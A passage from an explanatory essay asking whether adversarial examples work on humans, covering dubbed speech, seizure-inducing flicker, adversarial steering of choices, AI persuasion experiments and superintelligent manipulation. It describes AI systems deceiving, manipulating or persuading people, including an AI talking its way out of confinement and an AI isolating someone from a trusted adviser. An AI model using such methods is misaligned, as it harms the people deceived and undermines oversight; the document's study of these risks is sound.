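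Gradients would be even more useful. Guo and colleagues computed each perturbation for their monkey in 100 gradient steps, while blind search would have to test the pixel values one at a time. Some of an emulation's calculations might not be differentiable, but attackers have used approximate gradients to break network defences that relied on such calculations. An attacker could also detect slight rises in the emulation's internal evidence for "cat" long before its answer changed.

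The attacker would still have to show the image on a screen to a moving eye, so the search would also have to average over viewing conditions. The real person would also keep learning after the copy was made, so the two would gradually diverge. Even with complete access, an attacker can find only weaknesses that exist. If a thorough search on an emulation found no way to make a picture of bananas look like a crocodile with changes of 1% per pixel value, that would be far better evidence for the crocodile conjecture than anything available now.

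## Do crafted sounds, choice sequences or words work on people?

The experiments described so far used still pictures, mainly because researchers first found networks to be brittle on pictures. An attacker could also use sound, flashing light, a series of rewards or plain text. Viewing angle, lighting and eye movements interfere less with these than with faint patterns in a photograph, and they hardly interfere with text at all.

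### Dubbed speech

In the McGurk effect, seeing a speaker's lips changes what a listener hears. When a recording of "baa" is played over a video of someone mouthing "vaa", people may hear "vaa" or "gaa", even if they know about the trick. Wichmann and Geirhos did not count visual illusions as adversarial examples because each one depends on a special arrangement. In *A Surprising Density of Illusionable Natural Speech*, Guan and Valiant (2019) measured how many ordinary words and sentences the McGurk effect can make people mishear.

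The researchers first had ten people label videos that paired a single speech sound with the lip movements for another. Vowels were hard to confuse, but mismatched lip movements could change how people heard ten of the consonants. The researchers then sampled 200 common words from the novels of Project Gutenberg, an online library of old books, and found that 147 contained a vulnerable consonant. For each of these words, they filmed a speaker saying it with different consonants and played the sound of the original word over the video.

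Twenty people each watched half of the clips, listened to the other half without video, and wrote down what they heard. They got 24.8% of the words wrong with the misleading video and 10.0% without it. For 17% of the 200 sampled words, the video raised the error rate by more than 30 percentage points. Only about ten people saw each clip, so the error rates for individual words are rough.

Whole sentences give listeners more context to correct a mishearing. Guan and Valiant sampled short sentences from *Little Women*, picked 32 they expected to be vulnerable to the illusion, and showed videos of them to 1,306 people online, who could play each clip once. People misheard 32.8% of the sentences dubbed over mismatched lips, compared with 13.4% when the lips matched. One viewer heard "I can't bear saints" as "I can't wear skates". Dubbing raised the error rate by more than ten percentage points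 for 23 sentences. Guan and Valiant report this as 11.5% of 200 sampled sentences, but elsewhere they say they sampled 300, in which case the share would be 7.7%. The true share may be higher, because they tried the illusion on only a small part of the sample.

These attacks were untargeted, so the researchers counted any mishearing as a success. Different viewers of the same clip often wrote down different things. One transcribed "Of course that settled it" as "Of course Max settled it", and another as "up course bat saddle it". The method could garble an emergency announcement for people who can see the attacker's screen, but these experiments don't show that it could make them hear a message the attacker chose.

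An attacker could predict fairly well which words to use. A simple model predicted the size of the illusion for new words from their vulnerable consonants and where in the word those consonants fall, with a correlation of 0.57.

Guan and Valiant acknowledge that their clips are not strictly adversarial examples, because a video whose lip movements don't match the voice is not close to any normal video. Listeners also have good reason to rely on lip movements, which normally match the voice. But the result weakens the claim that illusions are isolated curiosities, since this one extends to a fair share of ordinary speech.

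Guan and Valiant also looked for illusions made from sound alone, like the 2018 recording in which about half of listeners heard "Laurel" and half "Yanny". They searched 5,000 synthesised words for ones with a similar mix of high and low frequencies, then filtered and slowed them. They tested five clips on a group of 15 listeners, who disagreed about what they heard in every one. For "worlds", five people heard the right word, four heard "yikes" or something close to it, and six heard "nights" or "lights". The researchers doubt that the method would work for most words.

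### Flashing lights and seizures

Flickering light is the clearest case of a sensory input that disables people. It can cause seizures in people with photosensitive epilepsy. In 1997, an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* on Japanese television included a few seconds of red and blue light alternating at 12 flashes per second. *Electroclinical characteristics of photosensitive epilepsy* reports that 685 Japanese children had seizures. According to *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings*, 76% of the cases were first seizures, so most of the victims had no reason to look away.

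*International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* explains that photosensitive people have unusually excitable brains, and that a seizure begins when a stimulus excites a critical population of neurons in the visual cortex. An often-cited estimate is that 1 person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy. Estimates of how many people show an abnormal brain response to flashing light range from 0.3% to 8%, though many of them never have a seizure. Photosensitivity is most common between the ages of 8 and 25, a range that includes much of the audience for cartoons.

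The flicker affected children in different rooms, watching different televisions, because it doesn't depend on fine detail. If a large part of the screen alternates between two colours, almost all of the same cells remain exposed to the same alternation when the eye drifts by a few arcminutes. Blur affects only the edges of the flashing area. Blinking at the usual rate would hide only about five of the 72 flashes in a six-second sequence, even if the blinks were long.

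Viewing conditions change the strength of the stimulus. *Reflex Epilepsy* lists sitting less than a metre from the screen, brighter light and a darker room among the things that make television-induced seizures more likely. *Photo-Dependent Reflex Seizures* describes an experiment in which a small screen was less likely to provoke an abnormal response than a large one at the same distance. A viewer can therefore reduce the risk by moving back and turning on a lamp. But ordinary differences between living rooms only weaken the flicker, whereas they can scramble a pattern of single pixels.

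The broadcast had little else in common with a fine-grained perturbation. The flashes were obvious and changed much of the picture by a large amount. They caused an involuntary reaction in a small minority of viewers, rather than a wrong judgement in most. Nobody designed the sequence to cause harm, so it does not meet even the loose definition of an adversarial example, though a deliberate copy would.

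This hazard was also easy to regulate once people understood it, because a few measurable properties define it. According to *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children*, broadcasting guidelines now restrict flashes that are faster than three per second or cover more than a quarter of the screen. After Japan introduced its rules, seizures attributed to television became less common there. Products outside the rules can still cause harm, and the same paper describes two children who had seizures from toy pens with flashing red lights. Such rules work only against inputs already known to be dangerous.

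### Training an adversary against a model of human choice

Flicker exploits a medical condition. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) instead searched by computer for weaknesses in how ordinary people learn from experience.

They first trained a small network, the learner model, to predict what people do in a simple task. After each trial, the network takes in the person's last action, the reward it earned and whatever is now on the screen. It updates an internal state that summarises the history so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. Training minimises

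L = −Σ log π(a),

where π(a) is the probability that the network gave to the action the person actually took, and the sum runs over all trials and people. An action that the network had thought 80% likely adds 0.22 to the loss, while one it had thought 50% likely adds 0.69. The networks were tiny, with between 3 and 10 internal units depending on the task.

The researchers then froze the learner model and trained a second network, the adversary, against it. The adversary chose what the simulated person would see or earn on each trial, and received its own reward whenever the simulated person did what the attacker wanted. Its training took hundreds of thousands of steps, far more than anyone could run on real people.

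Finally, they used the trained adversary on new volunteers. In two of the three tasks, the learner model updated its internal state from each volunteer's real choices, and the adversary used that state to decide its next move.

| Task | What the adversary controlled | Limit | New volunteers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two squares | Which square would pay on each trial | Exactly 25 payments for each square | 157 | 70% of choices went to the target square, against 50% for no preference |
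| Pressing a key for one signal but not another | The order of the signals | 90% "press", 10% "don't press" | 139 | 11.7 errors on average, against 9.5 with a random order |
| Investing with a partner for ten rounds | The share of each investment repaid | Five levels, from 0% to 100% | 209 and 155, for two adversaries | Both adversaries moved earnings towards their goals |

In the first task, the adversary assigned payments to the target square on trials when the volunteer was likely to choose it. It used up the other square's 25 payments on trials when the volunteer was unlikely to choose that square and see them. Someone who chooses the target 70 times gives the adversary 70 chances to use up those payments unseen. The adversary never falsified a result, because it had to set both squares' payments before each choice. People saw the target square pay more often when they chose it than the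 other square did, so it was sensible for them to prefer it, even though the evidence was misleading.

In the second task, the adversary caused outright mistakes, but only about 2.2 more per person over 350 trials. It could not adapt to individuals in this task, and it mostly worked by putting more of the "don't press" signals late in the session, when people were more likely to press by habit. The researchers included only volunteers who made fewer than 32 errors.

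The third task was an investment game. In each round, the volunteer received 20 units and could send some of them to a partner, played by the adversary. The experimenter tripled whatever the volunteer sent, and the adversary decided how much to return. One adversary was trained to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned reliably more than a partner who repaid at random. The other adversary was trained to equalise earnings and produced a reliably smaller gap between the two players. Dezfouli and colleagues plot these differences but don't state their size in the text.

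The attack transferred from the model to people much better than the faint perturbations of photographs did. In the two-square task, the adversary got the learner model to choose the target 76.4% of the time and people 70% of the time, so people's bias above 50% was about three-quarters of the model's. In the picture experiments of Veerabadran and colleagues, people showed only about 6% of a network's bias when the perturbations were smallest. One obvious reason is that Dezfouli and colleagues trained their learner model on human choices in the same task, whereas the picture attacks used networks trained to label photographs.

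The match between surrogate and victim mattered. The bias fell to about 55% when the researchers ran the adversary designed for humans against a standard learning algorithm. The adversary designed for that algorithm achieved a bias of only about 58% against the model of human choice.

The attacker also had other unusual advantages. The volunteers earned 40 cents plus a cent or so for each reward, had almost no information except what the attacker chose to give them, and could not consult anyone or leave for a better offer. Someone choosing a bank or a political party has many other sources of evidence.

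### Later work on steering choices

Dan and Loewenstein (2019) introduced the two-square task in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, which launched a competition to see who could bias people's choices most. Teams could use either mathematical models of learning or general psychological principles. Dan, Plonsky and Loewenstein (2025) report in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* that an approach based on a quantitative model worked best.

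*Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* reports that the contest paired each of 3,521 people with one algorithm. It describes an entry based on people's liking for regular patterns. Choosing the favoured side produced rewards at steadily growing intervals, and choosing the other side broke the pattern.

People differ in how far such schedules move them. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted networks with only four internal units to people's choices in a two-option task and a key-pressing task. They classed 36% of people as resistant. Behaviour before the manipulation also predicted susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60 between their measure of a person's starting tendencies and the later effect. An attacker could use such a measure to pick victims. George and colleagues propose using it for defence, by checking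 a service's records for users whose choices have drifted outside the normal range.

Other researchers have begun to study attacks by AI systems that work alongside people. In *Learning to Lie*, Musaffar (2026) examines small teams that include a hostile AI assistant and do a task in which members decide how much influence to give one another.

### Why sensory noise doesn't protect readers

A volunteer in the two-square task sees a smiling or a sad face after each choice. The face means the same thing even if the screen is dim or the person's eyes drift. The same is true of all written language, so the analog argument does not cover it.

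Suppose a signal can only be 0 or 1, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 is added to it. A receiver who rounds to the nearer value makes a mistake only if the noise exceeds 0.5 in the wrong direction. That is five standard deviations, which happens about three times in ten million. Reading is more complicated than rounding, but it also removes small variations. The light from a printed "e" changes with the angle, the lamp and the position of the eye, and a reader still sees an "e". If a letter is smudged, the reader can usually work it out from the rest of the word.

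An attacker who uses text knows exactly which words will arrive without knowing anything about the reader's screen, room or retina. The same text can reach a million people unchanged, and a company can test a message on one group and then send the same message to another. None of this is true of an image perturbation whose effect depends on faint differences in brightness.

Rounding also removes any change smaller than a letter. A change of 0.01 to the signal above would be lost along with the noise, and a writer cannot reliably nudge readers towards a belief by slightly altering the shape of an "e". Every effective change has to be to the words, their order or the punctuation, where the reader can see it. Even so, a 200-word message with two acceptable choices for each word has 2²⁰⁰ possible versions, or about 10⁶⁰.

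The exactness ends once the reader has recognised the words. Their effect then depends on the reader's attention, mood, memory and existing beliefs, which vary between people and from day to day. The attacker still has no gradient and cannot reset the reader after a failed attempt. Readers can also protect themselves by rereading a message, looking up its claims or showing it to a friend, which viewers of a briefly shown picture cannot do.

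### How far AI conversation moves opinions

The best evidence on how strongly words affect people now comes from experiments in which chatbots argue for political positions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, also published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 language models about one of 707 issues. Participants rated their agreement with the model's assigned position before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group.

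The most persuasive model, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved agreement by an average of 11.76 points on a scale from 0 to 100. This doesn't mean that about 12% of people changed sides. Conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

Several of the comparisons bear on how much an attacker gains by optimising:

| Change | Gain in persuasion (percentage points) |
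|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to supply facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Picking the best of at least 12 replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Picking the best of at least 12 replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Tailoring to the individual | 0.43 |

Picking the best of 12 replies is the closest of these to an adversarial attack. The researchers used a reward model as a surrogate for the listener. They trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change a person's belief, then used it to choose the most promising reply at every turn. This raised the effect of a small model that anyone could run from about 6 points to 9, matching a much larger commercial model.

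Tailoring to each person added little, although the attackers knew people's initial attitudes and, with some methods, their age, gender and politics. However, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a conflicting finding by Matz and others that AI messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive than unmatched ones.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared frontier models with skilled people. Across four experiments, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations, without being told whether their partner was human. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The figures below are again average shifts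 in agreement, compared with a chat about a neutral topic:

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters coached on the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who had opposed the assigned position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with the different groups of humans. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased donations by 21.3 pence over the control group, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased them by 6.6 pence.

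The researchers attribute the lead mainly to the amount of information. AI replies averaged 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to short replies at human speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points), and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the 13 groups in the first two studies, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. These limits changed length, speed and number of claims together, so the result doesn't prove that the claims alone made the difference.

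Most of the effect faded. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In September 2026, the researchers contacted participants in the expert comparison again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who replied, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers found no lasting effect on donations. Nobody knows yet whether repeated conversations would maintain or increase the shift.

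The participants were paid volunteers who agreed to discuss an assigned topic with a stranger, and they talked for a median of 14 minutes. Someone trying to influence the public would first have to get that much attention, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that exposure may matter more in practice than how persuasive each conversation is.

### Is persuasion an adversarial example?

Persuasion does not meet the strict definition of an adversarial example. The persuader does not make a small change to an original message. Questions of policy often have no agreed right answer, and a person who changes their mind after hearing a good argument has not made an error.

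Under the loose definition, the answer depends on whether these conversations caused failures of judgement. The altered panda photograph still contains the information needed to classify it correctly, but the network gets it wrong. A person who believes a false statistic may reason well from it but lacks the information needed to reach the right answer. This is deception, which requires no weakness beyond a willingness to believe what others say. The two-square task is similar, because each result was real but the adversary controlled which results people saw.

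Some of the findings on persuasion look more like a flaw in judgement. In the expert comparison, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of what they heard that was inaccurate. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

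One explanation the researchers consider is that people treat the number of arguments as a sign of how strong a case is. If so, that cue would resemble the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described in networks. It is useful in ordinary life because a strong case usually has more facts behind it, but an attacker can easily give many arguments for a weak case. The data don't distinguish this from more innocent explanations, such as a longer list being more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing.

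Attacks on trust in AI advice come closer to the loose sense, because advice can be plainly right or wrong. *When AI Persuades* (2026) tested misleading explanations attached to an AI system's answers. An attacker who controlled only the explanation could make people trust the system more or less than it deserved. The most effective explanations imitated trustworthy experts, again using a cue that normally helps people.

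Experiments have so far found little sign of hidden trigger phrases that bypass a reader's judgement. AI persuaded people about as well as trained debaters once it had to write at their speed, and plain information worked better than emotional or moral techniques. But these experiments were not designed to find triggers. They told models to supply information, and the selection method searched very little, choosing among about a dozen fluent replies at a time.

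A closer test of the strict idea would keep a message's claims fixed, use a search to change only a few words, and check whether new readers reliably reach the opposite judgement. The limit on changed words would correspond to ε. None of the persuasion experiments above ran such a test.

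## How hard would it be for a superintelligence to manipulate people with crafted inputs?

A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI system that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. It could presumably build better models of the brain than anyone has today and search them more thoroughly for inputs that affect people. But it could control people with crafted pictures or sounds only if inputs with the desired effect exist, it can find them, and they still work after passing through a real screen, room and eye. The inputs would also have to make people do something useful to the superintelligence, rather than just misname a picture.

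An attack works only if the answer to all four questions is yes. If each yes were 50% likely, given a yes to the questions before it, the chance of a working attack would be 0.5⁴, about 6%. Greater intelligence mainly helps with finding the inputs. It also helps with delivery, because a better model can account for more viewing conditions. But greater intelligence cannot create a weakness the brain doesn't have.

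The answers depend on how strong an effect the attacker wants:

| | A slight bias | A chosen wrong label | Control over actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do such inputs exist? | Yes | Yes, with fairly large changes | Unknown |
| Can an attacker find them? | Yes, with ordinary networks | Yes, with robustified networks | Probably only with a far better model of the brain |
| Do they survive delivery? | Yes, on participants' own screens | Yes, on participants' own screens | Unknown |
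| Do they produce useful behaviour? | Not shown | Only where the label decides the action | Yes, by definition |

For most purposes, an attacker gains nothing by making someone see a frog instead of a dog. The exceptions are a few jobs in which people act directly on what a picture seems to show, such as approving or removing photographs for a website.

### A talk and a science-fiction story

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), one of the researchers behind the paired-picture experiments, worries about much stronger effects. In the talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, he describes losing two hours at a time to Twitter, although its algorithm is simple and only rearranges existing posts. He thinks he would have no chance of resisting a system that generated video, sound and text live and used his online history to target him. He says it could make him addicted or outraged, or sell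 him any brand of soda. He thinks adversarial examples suggest that such targeted control of a neural system is possible, and that the paired-picture results suggest this applies to people to some degree.

During the talk, he showed the audience two versions of a picture with no cat in it, both altered with a perturbation budget of two brightness steps, and asked which looked more like a cat. By his estimate, about 50% more hands went up for the version altered towards "cat", which would be a split of 60 to 40. However, people in an audience can copy each other, and he reports a bias of only 2 to 3 percentage points in the experiments at that budget.

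The picture experiments are weak evidence about addictive feeds such as Twitter's, because they concern changes that people don't notice. A feed holds people's attention with posts that they can see and want to read. A feed that did this better would be adversarial only in the loose sense, but it could be dangerous even if human vision had no hidden weaknesses.

A science-fiction story published online in 2025 imagines a far more extreme attack, in which lights in the night sky take over the mind of anyone who watches them for a few minutes. The victims then spread the effect to others through gestures and sounds. Commenters argued about whether anything like this could happen.

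The commenter who defended the idea estimated that vision carries about 8 million bits of information per second. They argued that this information changes the brain's chemistry, and that advertising shows it can change behaviour. A strong enough optimiser should therefore be able to find a sequence of images that makes neurons work together to produce the behaviour the attacker wants. The commenter expected such images to look strange and to need several minutes of viewing, and guessed that normal-looking ones would be no stronger than very good advertising. They conceded that much of their case was based on hunches.

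Another exchange was about whether the main obstacle is finding such an input or whether one exists at all. One commenter suggested that the attack in the story works badly because the attackers get so little feedback from their victims. The story's author replied that an AI could create people to experiment on, and that the real obstacle was the difficulty of overwriting someone's mind with a brief picture.

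### How much information reaches the brain?

The figure of 8 million bits per second is close to an estimate by Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006), in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*. They recorded from guinea pig retinas while showing them films of natural scenes. The cells whose fibres form the optic nerve sent an average of 6 to 13 bits per second, depending on their type. The guinea pig has about 100,000 of these cells in each eye, which together send about 875,000 bits per second. A human eye has about a million, so at the same average rate it would send

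1,000,000 × 8.75 ≈ 8.75 million bits per second.

This is an extrapolation from guinea pigs to people. It also treats every cell as an independent channel, although the cells' signals partly overlap.

Other estimates differ widely. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, calculate the most information the optic nerve could carry if strong stimuli made all its cells fire rapidly. *The restless brain* gives a much lower figure for the nerve and even lower figures for later stages. The rate also varies for a single eye. Milosavljevic, Storchi and colleagues (2018), in *Photoreceptive retinal ganglion cells control the information rate of the optic nerve*, found that retinal cells fire more and convey more information in brighter light.

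| Stage | Bits per second | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Cones of one eye | 1.6 billion | Zheng and Meister |
| Optic nerve, upper limit | 100 million | Zheng and Meister |
| Optic nerve, natural scenes | 8.75 million | Scaled up from Koch and colleagues |
| Optic nerve, lower estimate | 1 million | *The restless brain* |
| Input layer of V1 | 10,000 | *The restless brain* |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 | Zheng and Meister |
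| Reading English | 28–45 | Zheng and Meister |
| Behaviour in general | about 10 | Zheng and Meister |

Zheng and Meister get the last figure by counting how many different actions a person could take in a given time. An expert typist, for example, types two words a second, which is ten characters at five per word. English is so predictable that each character carries about 1 bit, so the typist produces 10 bits per second. They ignore small variations, such as how hard the typist strikes each key, because these make no difference to the task.

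So the commenter's figure is reasonable, and vision carries far more information than anyone would need to specify an action. At 8.75 million bits per second, one second of vision carries as many bits as ten days of behaviour. On these figures, possible courses of action vastly outnumber possible visual inputs, as a sceptic in the same discussion argued, only if one compares a brief glance with weeks of activity.

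A wide range of possible inputs does not give an attacker control over the output. A smoke alarm takes in air that could contain any mixture of thousands of chemicals, but it can only sound or stay silent. Some harmless mixtures, such as steam from a shower, will set it off by mistake, but none will make it play a tune, because nothing inside it connects the sensor to a tune. People can do vastly more than a smoke alarm, but the question is still which inputs can cause which actions.

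### Does vision act only through recognition?

Sceptics in the discussion argued that vision influences action through a narrow stage, in which the brain recognises what something looks like. On this view, an advertisement affects people much as seeing the same events in real life would. An attacker could change what a picture seems to show but could not bypass recognition to control what the viewer does next.

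One commenter made a similar point using a distinction from computer security. Engineers try to keep a system's data separate from the instructions for processing it. Advertising reaches people as data, which they interpret in pursuit of their own goals. The lights in the story would have to change the instructions directly.

Zheng and Meister's figures are consistent with a narrow stage in human processing. People recognise objects at 30 to 50 bits per second and read at 28 to 45. If a picture can affect behaviour only by being recognised, it has little or no advantage over text, even though millions of bits enter the eye.

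Zheng and Meister consider the objection that the brain may absorb much more than a person is aware of. They discuss an experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, which changed the wiring of their visual cortex. The kittens saw edges oriented within a range of about 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. Even a brain that learned this perfectly would have gained only log₂(180/40) ≈ 2 bits. Deliberate memorising is also slow. The record holder in one contest studied binary digits for five minutes and recalled 1,467 of them, or about 5 bits per second.

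This is evidence against the concerned commenter's guess that what people see changes their brains much faster than their behaviour shows. It is not conclusive, because nobody designed the stripes or the digits to change a brain as much as possible.

Flickering light is a clear exception to the narrow stage, since it can trigger a seizure in a photosensitive child before the child recognises anything. But an attacker has very little control over the effect. A seizure disables the victim, and no known variation of the flicker makes the victim open a door or transfer money instead.

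The sceptics also expected the effect of crafted inputs to vary with the person, the viewing angle and the person's mood. In the experiments with altered animal pictures, the attack worked across many people and screens, which partly addresses this concern. Nobody has tested the effect of mood. An attack meant to produce a complicated action would probably be more sensitive to these differences, because it would have to influence more of the brain in exactly the right way.

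The altered animal images confuse people even though, pixel by pixel, they are much closer to the original photograph than to a typical picture of the target. They are counterexamples to a sceptical commenter's claim that every image known to confuse people is objectively similar to what they confuse it with, as measured by pixel differences, for instance.

But the same images support the commenter's broader argument. Perturbations that work on very different networks tend to look more meaningful to people. They seem to rely on features that any good visual system would use, such as the outline of a frog, rather than on quirks of a particular network. An attacker who uses a frog's outline gets the response people normally have to a frog.

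### Cults and hypnosis

Those who fear stronger attacks point out that people already lose control of their behaviour sometimes. Cults persuade members to give up their money and families, and some members recruit others, as the victims in the story do. Hypnosis seems to make people act on instructions more directly.

The sceptics replied that cults influence people by much more powerful means than a crafted picture. A cult controls much of what its members see and hear over a long period, responds to what they do, and rewards them for obeying. Its members can recruit others with simple verbal instructions, whereas the victims in the story would have to reproduce precise patterns that they could not have made on purpose. Cult members also still act like people with unusual priorities, not like people who have lost their minds.

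Hypnosis is even weaker evidence. The person has to understand the instructions, so the instructions pass through the same bottleneck as any other speech. The person has also agreed to take part, and the state ends on its own. A lasting effect would need some mechanism to sustain it against the brain's tendency to return to normal.

These replies rebut the idea that a picture could take over a mind. They are much weaker evidence that people are safe, because an AI system could copy the cult's methods by talking to someone every day, remembering what worked, and adapting to their responses. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that AI systems would have advantages over human cult leaders, since it is easier to persuade people to believe in a god that answers prayers. The essay also cites "AI psychosis", its term for cases in which people have acted against their own interests after long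 involvement with a chatbot. These cases involve extended conversation in plain words and don't require any hidden weakness in perception.

### Could a deeper understanding of the brain reveal new weaknesses?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue from how little anyone knows about the brain. They note that researchers can now design optical illusions that nobody could have invented fifty years ago, because the visual cortex is one of the easiest brain areas to study, and that other areas are much less understood. A superintelligence that understood those areas might create "memory illusions", such as a reliable false memory of an instruction from one's boss, or "reasoning illusions" that reliably cause an error in thinking.

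Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Maybe, maybe not" to the question of whether a deep enough understanding would allow brains to be hacked. They say their wider argument doesn't depend on such hacking being possible, since a much weaker attack would be enough to defeat humanity.

The history of illusions supports a modest version of their point, because better knowledge of vision did lead to new ways of fooling it. But the new illusions have only changed what people see. Because we know little about memory and reasoning, we shouldn't rule out similar tricks there, but our ignorance gives us no particular reason to expect them to be strong or easy to aim.

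Evolution provides some reason to expect people not to be easy for untrusted parties to manipulate, an argument that *Risks from AI persuasion* mentions. Ancestors who obeyed any stranger with the right trick would have left fewer descendants. But this selection protects people best against tricks that human manipulators could have used, and no ancestor had to cope with a rapidly flashing screen or a picture computed from a neural network. The essay also says that better text and video generation might greatly increase the power of short persuasive encounters.

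Another sceptical argument, from *The Power of Intelligence*, is that some domains have ceilings that no amount of intelligence can overcome, including predicting the behaviour of the human brain. That would be a serious problem for an attacker who needed one person to do an exact thing at an exact moment, but it matters less to an attacker who can accept an average effect. Similarly, someone who loads a die can't predict the next throw but still wins over a hundred throws.

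Some writers on AI safety apply the idea of adversarial examples to values as well as perception. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes a comparison of a person to a badly designed AI that is "full of security holes" and has passed safety tests only on a narrow range of inputs. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs that differ from their training data, and on this view human moral judgement can be expected to fail in similar ways.

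An AI system might find inputs that fool people even if it isn't trying to do harm. If it searches for whatever a person will approve of most strongly, it may settle on an option or argument that is extremely appealing but wrong. Deliberate manipulation would be easier to optimise than defence, because an attacker can check whether the target agrees, while a defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful information, which is much harder to measure.

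The main objection to the analogy is that people can reason explicitly about an intuition and notice when something is wrong. Neural networks fail on pictures that differ only slightly from ones they classify correctly, whereas people have used reasoning to cope with environments quite unlike those in which they evolved. Supporters reply that reasoning and intuition can be wrong in the same direction, particularly when someone wants a conclusion to be true.

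Both sides have a point, but changing someone's values is only loosely analogous to fooling them with a picture. In the picture experiments, everyone agrees what the original photograph shows. The right answer about values is often unclear, so it is often hard to tell whether an argument has corrupted someone's values or improved them. A commenter on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* thinks a solution would probably require progress on how to do philosophy, since more adversarial training would not be enough.

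### What would a shift of two percentage points do to a million choices?

Even without control over individuals, an attacker might gain from a slight bias across a large population. The smallest perturbations in the experiments by Veerabadran and colleagues moved choices from 50% to 52%. In a million choices, that is

1,000,000 × (0.52 − 0.50) = 20,000 more for the attacker's target.

Participants had no other reason to call one omelette more cat-like than another, so even a very weak influence could decide their choice. Although many elections are decided by margins smaller than this effect, voters and shoppers usually have other reasons for their choices, such as loyalty, price or habit, so the same influence may sway them less.

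As a simple model, suppose the perturbation multiplies everyone's odds of choosing the attacker's option by the same factor. A shift from 50% to 52% changes the odds from 1 to 0.52/0.48, so the factor is about 1.083.

| Chance of choosing the attacker's option before | Chance after | Extra choices per million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52% | 20,000 |
| 10% | 10.7% | 7,400 |
| 1% | 1.08% | 820 |

Now suppose 100,000 of a million voters are undecided, and the rest are evenly split between the two sides, each 99% likely to vote for their side. The attacker gains about 2,700 votes, 2,000 from the undecided and 700 from everyone else. This is far fewer than 20,000, but it could still decide a close race.

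The model assumes that a faint pattern in a photograph affects a vote as strongly as it affects a judgement about cats, so even this total is not a forecast. No experiment has shown that such patterns affect votes at all, and choosing a candidate is a different task from judging which image looks more like a cat.

The same arithmetic can't be applied to purchases either, but a large shopping site could measure the effect directly. If a million customers each chose between two equally popular products, each product's total would typically differ from 500,000 by about 500 through chance. A shift of 2,000, a tenth of the shift in the example, would be easy to detect.

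### Would a capable system choose crafted pictures?

An AI system could also get people to do things by persuading them, lying to them or paying them. A system that could find powerful crafted inputs would presumably be good at these methods too.

| Route | What the attacker needs | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Crafted pictures | A good model of human vision and control over what people see | A slight bias, or a chosen label if the changes are large |
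| Persuasion | People's time and attention | Changes of opinion that mostly fade, and some immediate actions such as donations |
| Deception | A false claim that people won't check | Actions that would make sense if the claim were true |
| Payment | Money and a way to send it | Most tasks that people will do for pay |

Words have a great advantage over crafted pictures in precision. At about 1 bit per character, a 50-word instruction with five characters per word contains 250 bits, enough to pick out one of about 10⁷⁵ possible instructions. At the rates in Zheng and Meister's table, a person can read it in six to nine seconds. It can give an address, a deadline and what to do if nobody answers the door. Nobody has shown that a crafted picture can communicate anything comparable without containing words.

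The evidence for persuasion is also much better. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, calls the results of the comparison between AI and expert human persuaders definitive, though most of the change in opinion later faded. That fading may matter less if the attacker needs only one action, such as a donation or a signature.

People have sometimes given in even when they knew they were facing an adversary. The Spectator describes a 2002 experiment in which Yudkowsky tested whether an AI confined to a computer could talk its way out. A person played the AI in an online chat and had two hours to persuade a human gatekeeper to release it. At least two gatekeepers did, even though they had been warned that the AI was dangerous and had nothing of value to offer. These were role-playing games with very few participants, so they are weak evidence about what people would do if the danger were real.

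Deception needs even less from the victim, who can behave sensibly and still be fooled. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes an AI telling someone that a trusted adviser is secretly working against them. The AI offers evidence for the claim and mixes it with plenty of accurate help, and every source that seems to confirm it traces back to the same AI. According to the essay, an AI with no safeguards around it could persuade most people to do something slightly crazy this way. It probably couldn't convince them that 1 + 1 = 3, the essay says, but an attacker rarely needs anyone to believe something so absurd.

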